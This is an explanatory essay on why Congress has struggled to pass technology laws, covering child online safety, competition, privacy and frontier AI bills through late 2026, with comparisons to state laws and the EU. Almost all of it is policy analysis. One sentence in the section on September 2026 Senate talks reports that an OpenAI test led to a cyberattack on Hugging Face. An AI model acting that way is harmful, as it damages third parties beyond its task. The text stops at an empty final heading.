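After the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024, its sponsors negotiated a revised text with X, Elon Musk's social media company, to try to address the House's free-speech objections. They released it that December. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the goal but still worried about free speech, and he didn't schedule a vote. X supported the bill, so the platforms did not all oppose it.

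In 2026 the House passed a child safety bill, though the Senate wanted a different one. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, combined 12 measures and had cleared committee in March on a party-line vote. In June Pallone and the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, agreed on a version that added data privacy protections for minors and let states pass stricter laws. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the House passed it on 29 June by 267 to 117. Leaders had used an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill cleared that threshold by only 11 votes.

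On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which included the Kids Online Safety Act. The two versions differ most in what they would require platforms to do.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Have "reasonable policies" against certain harms | A duty of care, meaning reasonable care to prevent harm to minors |
| **Harms covered** | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices | A longer list that includes eating disorders, compulsive use, anxiety and depression |
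| **View of the trade group NetChoice** | Unconstitutional, but an improvement on the Senate's | A "disastrous censorship regime" |

If a 14-year-old watches one video about dieting and then gets a feed full of them, the House bill would probably let the platform keep recommending those videos, because eating disorders are not on the bill's list. The Senate bill would require the platform to take reasonable care that its design did not promote an eating disorder. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors the Senate bill, has said she will not accept a law without this duty.

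The free-speech objection uses the same example. A platform's software may not distinguish a video that encourages starvation from one in which a teenager describes her recovery. If the company can be liable for showing the first but loses little by hiding the second, it has a reason to hide both. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a related objection to the House bill, which requires platforms to protect users they know are minors. To avoid liability, platforms may ask everyone for identification.

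Critics can hold these objections sincerely even though they suit the technology industry. The American Civil Liberties Union has opposed restrictions on online speech since the 1990s, before Meta existed. Some other critics are less independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, also defends online speech but gets part of its funding from technology companies. Bertrand and colleagues' work on corporate donations to charities is a reason for some caution about such groups, although the centre's arguments may still be right.

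The industry also helps create the legal uncertainty it cites in Congress. The trade group NetChoice has sued to block many state laws on children's internet use, and judges have often suspended them. House drafters left out the duty of care partly because they feared courts would strike it down, according to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026). A trade group can therefore weaken a federal bill by winning cases against state laws, without persuading any lawmaker that the bill is a bad idea. But judges decide those cases, and they would not suspend the laws if the constitutional arguments against them had no merit.

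### Where the child safety bills stand

Industry groups disliked both versions but preferred the House's. An unnamed industry source said companies were more familiar with a "reasonable" standard, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and one of the Senate bill's 76 co-sponsors, warned that lobbyists could exploit confusion about the differences between the two bills. He had already declared the revised House bill "dead in the Senate," as MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reports. When the sponsors of two similar bills refuse to compromise, groups that want no law benefit.

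Three days before the House voted on its bill, two experienced Democrats who both wanted to regulate social media companies also held nearly opposite views of what it would do. Cantwell said that it would let the companies get existing lawsuits against them thrown out. Pallone said he had written its preemption clause to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, including laws with a duty of care.

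Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act and other online safety measures if Congress also blocked state AI laws. Combining a popular bill with an unpopular one can help the unpopular one pass, but it can also sink both. Senators who supported child safety but wanted to protect their states' AI laws now had a reason to be wary of the whole package.

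In late August Meta settled claims by state attorneys general over harm to young users. It agreed to pay the states up to $18 billion, verify users' ages and set a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers. The settlement covers only Meta, lasts ten years and imposes no duty of care. It supports Culpepper and Thelen's prediction that courts would be a more lasting threat to platforms than elected politicians. It also makes it harder for other large platforms to argue that such controls are impractical.

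Within days of the settlement, a House subcommittee advanced a bill requiring parental consent before social media companies could use children's data, after dropping a proposed ban on children's accounts (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026). The House and Senate planned to negotiate over their competing bills in the fall (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026).

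By mid-November, some senators were trying to pass a narrower measure through the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes an amendment that would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Another bill, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI), passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House still had not taken it up.

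Both chambers spent months on the subject, so low public priority cannot explain this record. The design of Congress and real disagreement explain more. A majority in each chamber seems to want a law, but neither chamber's version can become law until the other accepts it. Industry pressure is most plausible as an explanation for the House bill's shorter list of harms. The June revisions show the limits of that pressure, since they let states pass stricter laws and dropped a technical feasibility clause that platforms could have used as an excuse for doing less.

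### Competition bills that never got a vote

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products, as when a search engine ranks its own shopping service above its rivals'. The Open App Markets Act would have required Apple and Google to let people install apps from other stores and to let developers use other payment systems. In early 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the first bill by 16 to 6 and the second by 20 to 2, with support from both parties.

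Neither bill got a vote in the full Senate or House. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had promised to hold a vote on the platform bill, but by the summer he said it lacked the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Its chief sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, said it had them. Calling a vote would have settled the question, but some Democrats in close races reportedly wanted to avoid one, and a failed vote would have used up several days that summer, when the Senate was also passing laws on guns, semiconductors, veterans' health care and climate change.

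Of the three efforts, the competition bills come closest to the usual story about lobbying. They would have imposed large costs on four or five companies and spread the benefits across millions of customers and smaller businesses, which is the imbalance Olson described. The chief executives of Apple and Google contacted senators personally. Bloomberg reported in September 2022 that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since the start of 2021. That figure covers lobbying on all subjects, so it greatly overstates what they spent on these two bills, but it leaves out advertising and donations to friendly groups.

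Spotify, Yelp and the video game maker Epic Games campaigned for the bills, and the Justice Department endorsed the platform bill. These companies had enough at stake to pay for lobbyists, just as State Farm had enough at stake to sue over airbags. In Becker's terms, pressure groups were competing, but the companies supporting the bills were much smaller than the companies the bills would regulate.

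Some of the opposition came from lawmakers with other concerns. In June 2022 four Democratic senators asked Klobuchar to change the platform bill because they feared it would stop companies from removing hate speech. If a platform banned an app whose users spread racist abuse, for example, the app's owner might sue, claiming that the platform had treated it worse than its competitors. Supporters of the bill thought the risk was small, but the senators' concern was too reasonable to dismiss as a cover for the industry.

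I would be easy to overstate how close the bills came to passing.

Committee members had chosen to work on antitrust law, and several who voted yes said they wanted changes before a final vote. But without a floor vote, senators never had to choose publicly between the companies and their critics. That suited the companies, which could have lost a recorded vote.

Congress did pass two smaller competition measures that December by attaching them to a must-pass spending bill. One raised the filing fees for large mergers, and the other made it easier for state attorneys general to keep antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen. Both strengthened enforcement of existing law without requiring the companies to change their business models.

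Senators from both parties reintroduced the app store bill in 2025, and Cammack introduced a similar one in the House, but Congress has still not passed either bill. Courts have again moved faster than Congress. In 2024 one federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and another ordered it to open its Android app store to competitors.

### What Congress did pass

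Congress has passed several technology laws since 2018, and the industry's position on each helps to show what kind of law can get through.

| Law | House vote | Senate vote | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-trafficking exception to platform immunity, 2018 | 388–25 | 97–2 | Opposed at first, then split |
| TikTok sale-or-ban law, 2024 | 360–58 | 79–18 | TikTok opposed it, and its rivals stood to gain |
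| Take It Down Act, 2025 | 409–2 | No recorded vote | Most large platforms supported it |
| Stablecoin law, 2025 | 308–122 | 68–30 | The crypto industry wanted it |

The 2018 law on online sex trafficking is the best example of Congress acting against the wishes of large platforms. Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the 2018 law removed that protection for sites that knowingly help sex traffickers. A trade group representing Google and Facebook opposed the Senate bill until November 2017, when sponsors narrowed its wording and the group began supporting it. Facebook then endorsed it publicly. Public anger at Backpage, a classified advertising site, had made it hard for the companies to oppose the bill outright, so they accepted the narrower version.

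The effects of FOSTA, a 2018 law against online sex trafficking, give some support to the free-speech objections to the Kids Online Safety Act. Two days after the Senate passed FOSTA, Craigslist shut its entire personals section to avoid the risk of liability for users' advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with trafficking. GAO found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

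TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, lobbied hard against the 2024 law, which required it to sell the app's American business or face a ban. TikTok showed its users a message urging them to call Congress, much as Uber had done with city governments. Calls flooded congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill by 50 to 0 the same day. Many members saw the campaign as proof that a Chinese-owned company could mobilise Americans. The final votes in the table overstate support for the TikTok provision because the bills also contained other measures, including foreign aid in the Senate's case.

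TikTok's popularity helped the company more after the law passed than before. President Trump, who had gained a large following on the app, repeatedly postponed enforcement in 2025 while he arranged a sale. The postponements fit Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power better than Congress's vote did.

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Meta, Google and other large companies supported it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Digital rights groups warned that people would abuse the process to remove lawful material. They had used similar arguments against the Kids Online Safety Act, but this time no large companies joined them, and only two House members voted no. This suggests that free-speech objections are more likely to stop a bill when an industry shares them, although the Take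 It Down Act covered a much narrower category of content.

The stablecoin law created federal rules for digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The crypto industry had spent heavily on elections through Fairshake and wanted the legitimacy that regulation would bring. Banks feared losing deposits and won a ban on issuers paying interest to token holders. The law is closer to Stigler's account of industries seeking regulation than to corrosive capture.

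The largest American technology companies did not unite against any of these four laws, as the industry-pressure explanation predicts. But all four were also narrower than a general privacy law, and narrow laws attract less disagreement of other kinds. The SECURE Data Act will be a more useful comparison, because it is broad and business groups support it. If Congress cannot pass it either, industry opposition will look like a weaker explanation for the earlier failures.

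### Who wrote Virginia's privacy law?

By June 2026, 22 states had passed general privacy laws while Congress was still arguing over a federal one. States face the same companies and many of the same disputes, but most have no filibuster, and one party often controls the whole state government. They also don't have to decide whether to override other states' laws. Their record is strong evidence that the design of Congress and the dispute over overriding state laws explain much of the federal failure.

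The contents of the state laws are better evidence of industry influence. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the privacy law Virginia passed that year, after increasing its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. The law gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Many other states then passed laws with a similar structure.

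A company can draft a law without having captured the legislature. Virginia had no general privacy law before this one, so its residents gained some rights. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture at most. Virginia's legislators may have wanted a modest law anyway, in which case Amazon gave them something like what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy.

Virginia's law limits data collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company has disclosed, and the same phrase has since appeared in Congress, in the SECURE Data Act. Europe's privacy law has similar language but does not let a company widen what it may collect simply by disclosing more purposes. Kentucky's law closely follows Virginia's, and the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the June hearing that "the model is proven" (IANS's *US privacy bill triggers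 clash over AI and data*, 2026). Backers presented the federal bill as a commonsense extension of state laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

Amazon's draft raised privacy protection in Virginia from almost nothing, but if Congress enacted that model and overrode stronger state laws, protection would fall in California and Maryland. A company can therefore gain a great deal from helping a state pass a mild law, even if the state is not an important market.

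States have found it hard to pass privacy laws that let individuals sue. In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill with a limited private right of action. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, arguing that it would make Vermont more hostile to business than any other state, and the state Senate upheld the veto. Business groups had lobbied against the bill, but Scott, a Republican, had long opposed imposing costs on employers and might have vetoed it anyway. Nearly all general state privacy laws leave enforcement to public officials, though California lets people sue over some data breaches.

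### Why Europe passed similar laws

The European Union passed a general privacy law in 2016, laws on online platforms and digital competition in 2022, and the AI Act in 2024. Companies lobbied heavily against parts of each. During the privacy debate, members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, and activists showed in 2013 that the wording of some was copied directly from documents by Amazon, eBay and other businesses. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, estimates that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU by 2025.

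The EU's competition law, the Digital Markets Act, is the closest comparison with the two American bills. It stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services and makes Apple allow other app stores on iPhones in Europe, which is much of what the bills would have done. The European Parliament approved it by 588 votes to 11 in July 2022, while Schumer was deciding whether to call a vote on the American bills. The same companies fought similar rules in both places that year and lost only in Europe, so their wealth and lobbying skill cannot fully explain why the American bills failed.

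Europe differs from the United States in at least two relevant ways. First, a proposal from the European Commission needs a majority in the Parliament and the support of 55 percent of national governments, representing 65 percent of the population. A 41 percent minority of the Parliament cannot block it with a filibuster, as 41 senators can, and unfinished proposals can usually survive an election. Second, the companies affected were mostly American, so few European politicians had to protect a local employer as John Dingell protected Ford. The difference in procedure supports the explanation based on the design of Congress, and the lack of local employers supports the one based on industry influence. A single comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

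Lobbying continued after the laws passed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The deadline would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. The Commission also proposed loosening parts of the privacy law, and the Parliament and national governments took up the proposals in 2026.

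Technology companies had lobbied for a delay, but European leaders had several other reasons to reconsider the laws. Many other European businesses had also asked for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, called for a two-year pause. In an influential 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed regulation for some of Europe's economic weakness. President Trump was also threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

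The delay to the AI Act also has a practical explanation. The organisations writing the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were running late, so enforcing the rules on time would have meant holding companies to unfinished requirements. That does not explain the proposed changes to the privacy law, which companies had been following since 2018. One of those changes, which technology companies had been asking for, would make it easier to train AI systems on Europeans' personal data.

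## AI legislation from 2023 to 2026

While European governments debated delaying their AI Act, Congress had not passed a general AI law. Most American AI companies needed Congress to act, because states had begun to regulate AI and only a federal law could reliably stop them.

### Two years of hearings

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. By June, members of Congress had introduced nearly 70 bills that touched on AI, according to Salon (2023).

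Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted to legislate on AI faster than ordinary hearings allow. He planned a series of "insight forums" with executives, scientists and advocates, which he hoped would do "years of work in a matter of months", according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2023). The Senate held nine of them behind closed doors in autumn 2023. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a road map that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left committees to write the laws.

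The committees had their own plans. Schumer had announced his effort before key committee leaders knew about it, according to *‘It’s got everyone’s attention’*, a news article from that spring. Meanwhile, the software lobby was encouraging leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee to put AI rules in their privacy bill. AI falls under more than two dozen congressional committees, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, so a broad bill encroaches on the jurisdiction of many chairs.

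Industry pressure is a poor explanation for congressional inaction in this period, because Congress never came close to passing a general AI bill that companies would have needed to stop. Companies did have plenty of access to lawmakers. The heads of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all attended the Senate's first AI Insight Forum in September 2023.

### Why AI companies need Congress to act

Suppose a federal law would cost an AI company $30 million a year and override all state AI laws. In 2023 the states had hardly any rules for AI developers, so the company would have been better off if Congress did nothing. If the company expects state laws to cost it $80 million a year by 2027, the same federal law would save it $50 million a year. The company could therefore go from opposing the law to supporting it without any change in its preferences.

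The company would gain even more from a federal law that overrides state laws and requires nothing, because it would save the full $80 million. The industry sought roughly this kind of law in 2025.

The states posed a real threat of regulation. Their legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). A single large state, such as California, can also regulate the whole country in practice, because companies train one model for everyone and will not build a separate one for that state.

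Needing a new law puts the industry in the position that consumer groups usually occupy, with every veto point working against it.

### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it.

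The bill was moving through budget reconciliation, so the ban needed a real effect on the budget, and Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, tied it to federal broadband money. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it, arguing that Congress should not stop the states without setting a federal standard.

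State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators also objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz and then abandoned the deal. Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (2025) credits her with killing the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The opposition was smaller than that vote suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. The vote is still strong evidence against the idea that large technology companies can get what they want from Congress by lobbying. The companies lost even though the president's party controlled both chambers and the bill could pass by simple majority.

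House Republican leaders tried again that November to pass a ban on state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, and Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter, a civil rights advocate quoted by Quinlan, saw the renewed attempt as a sign of how much the industry was spending on lobbying. Negotiators left the ban out of the final bill.

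On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. But the threat of such penalties can still deter states from passing new laws. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), the lawyer David Stauss said that the administration had helped to kill bills in states such as Utah and Florida.

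### What the states passed

Three states have passed laws aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models.

| Bill | Main requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut models down, hire outside auditors | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
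| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $10 million for a first violation | Governor Kathy Hochul demanded changes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, with independent audits every year from 2028 | The governor signed it in July 2026 |

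These bills are better evidence of industry influence than anything in Congress because each went through a series of drafts that can be compared. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, asking for specific changes. The following month Wiener removed a proposed new agency from the bill and limited the state's power to sue a company before its model had caused harm, crediting Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

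OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, even though a smaller model could be more dangerous if people used it in a hospital or a power grid. The objection was serious, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, shared it. But SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, also singled out the largest models. It dropped SB 1047's general duty to prevent catastrophes and, late in the process, a requirement for outside audits. Newsom's decisions suggest that the strength of the requirements mattered at least as much as which models the bill covered.

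New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. She proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's AI safety law. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and gained a new oversight office, but they lost the ban on releasing dangerous models. The maximum fine for a first violation was also cut by 90 percent.

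The industry wanted the changes to New York's AI law and got many of them after the legislature had finished voting. That is close to the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for, but Governor Hochul may have had other motives. She may have wanted to make compliance cheaper by matching California's law, or to avoid a lawsuit, since she signed the bill about a week after Trump issued an order threatening to sue states. This is weak capture at most, because New York had no such law before.

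Some of the industry's gains have not lasted. California's legislators removed an audit requirement in 2025, but the Illinois law included one the next year. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, neither of which revived the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. One requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

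### A bipartisan bill in the House

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

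Reports disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says that it would not have overridden Illinois's law. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office saying that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three.

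The draft drew opposition from industry, unions and members of both parties. NetChoice said the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called it a giveaway to the AI industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, said preemption was a "non-starter", and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had already started running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

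The sponsors introduced a revised and shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size.

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
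| Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual audit |
| Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also accept continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The new thresholds extended the audit requirement to some companies that the June draft had left out, such as a laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending.

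Preemption also became narrower. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for developers on catastrophic risks. States could keep their laws on how people use AI, on children and on state purchasing, but Trahan's summary no longer mentions a three-year limit on preemption. The sponsors seem to have made the clause more acceptable to critics by narrowing it, and more valuable to developers by dropping the time limit.

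The House referred the bill to two committees, and by early September neither had acted, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte also worked with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on a separate package of AI measures. PYMNTS (2026) called the package a placeholder for the next Congress because several committees would have to vote on their own parts of it and little time remained.

### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

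Critics make two opposite accusations of capture against AI companies. The first is that large developers welcome licences and safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and Altman's 2023 request for licensing is the best evidence for it.

OpenAI's later actions are evidence against the claim that it wanted licensing as a barrier to competitors. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. A company trying to keep out competitors would not be expected to drop its support for licensing as they multiplied.

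The texts do not fit the accusation well either. A developer that barely qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's audit and safety framework requirements spends about $333 million a year on AI. If meeting those requirements cost $10 million a year, it would add 3 percent to the developer's costs. A startup spending $50 million a year would be exempt. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but, according to the summary, not lower them. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said in a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that it would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape."

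The accusation of regulatory capture is more plausible when rules affect companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot restrict it or shut it down. A strict rule on controlling models could therefore favour companies that keep their weights private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even unintentionally. A true licence would also make capture theory more relevant again, since officials could refuse entry to new companies, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines.

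### Does preemption remove the only binding rules?

The opposite accusation is that companies want a federal law mainly to get rid of state laws. The failed 2025 proposal to ban state rules supports this almost completely. Several of the largest companies lobbied for the clause, which would have suspended state rules for a decade without putting federal safety rules in their place. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this was an attempt at corrosive capture.

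Companies defended the ban by saying they could not follow 50 sets of rules. This argument is fairly weak for the frontier safety laws, because the three states' laws are similar. For example, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The argument is stronger for the hundreds of state laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses of AI, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those in place.

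The FRONTIER Act would also give the public stronger enforcement in return for preemption. It would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend models for up to 90 days at a time if they posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 gives any official.

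Whether this is a good trade depends on enforcement. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without enough federal staff, the June draft's requirements would be "just words on paper". The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general enforce it, but they would be enforcing federal standards. Brad Carson, ARI's president, complained to Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor for state laws into a ceiling. The history of car safety lends his complaint some support. The 1966 law also required state standards to match federal ones, and the federal agency wrote very few for years afterward.

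One definition in the FRONTIER Act could make the standard quite lenient. Assessors would ask whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage would have an expected loss of $100 million, so it might pass easily if it were expected to produce $1 billion in benefits. The largest developers would also hire their own assessors, who would have a reason to keep them as clients. Under the bill, GAO would report every year on whether the assessors are independent of the industry.

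### The Senate talks of September 2026

Events over the summer made a stronger bill possible. In July an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. According to LaCasse, Coxon's resignation was a major reason that Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune negotiated a safety bill.

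Cruz had spent the previous year trying to limit regulation. His SANDBOX Act would have set up a programme for companies to test AI products under relaxed federal rules (Mondaq, *Congressional Activity on AI Builds on White House's Action Plan*). Now he was discussing a duty of care for AI developers. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could have asked companies to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

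On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation." Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted both mandatory national requirements and industry-led standards.

A week later, ARI and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders with different terms. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards (ARI 2026).

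| Company or group | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing in 2023; mandatory national safety rules in 2026, alongside industry-led standards |
| Anthropic | No ban on state laws without a federal standard; it also endorsed SB 53 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | The ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 |
| NetChoice | Less auditing and data sharing than the June 2026 draft required |
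| The ARI coalition | Government-set standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further |
| The White House | One national standard, without strict requirements on companies |

OpenAI and the ARI coalition both asked for mandatory safety rules, which would have been surprising in 2025. They disagreed about who should write the rules, and the coalition insisted that states keep the power to add their own.

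Negotiators in the bipartisan AI safety talks were already disagreeing over how far to go when Gold (2026) published *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September and that Cruz said there would be no committee action before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he told them.

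Smaller bills were also pending. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Department of Energy to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Hawley told Raw Story that their proposal was "pretty modest" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). In mid-September the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A bill from Cruz and Schatz would have required AI companies to offer family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

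### Public worry and the data centre votes

Americans were worried about AI well before it became a major political issue. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed near 50 percent through 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

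Those polls measure whether voters support AI rules, not how much the issue matters to them when they vote. By 2026 politicians were hearing about AI more often. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said it was consistently one of the top issues voters raised with him, if not the top one.

Voters approved limits or bans on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate halt to new data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the capacity companies planned to add.

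The ballot measures are good evidence of anger at data centres but weak evidence of support for any particular AI bill. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity prices or noise may have no view on safety audits. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI does not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters also punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption.

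### What the president did without Congress

The executive branch has used existing laws to regulate some of what Congress has not addressed in new legislation. Since 2022, it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China under export laws written for military and other sensitive technology.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, giving the government access up to 30 days before release. Ten days after news of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

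This system may restrain companies more than any state law does, but outsiders cannot easily check it. The White House described its framework to a few technology companies in August without publishing it. More than two dozen advocates asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. If only the companies know the rules, critics can't tell whether officials are favouring some companies over others.

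The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to give written reasons, and developers could appeal to a court. A company that had just lost two products to an export order might well prefer such a statute to none. This is another way congressional inaction can hurt the industry.

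### Why Congress had not acted by the election

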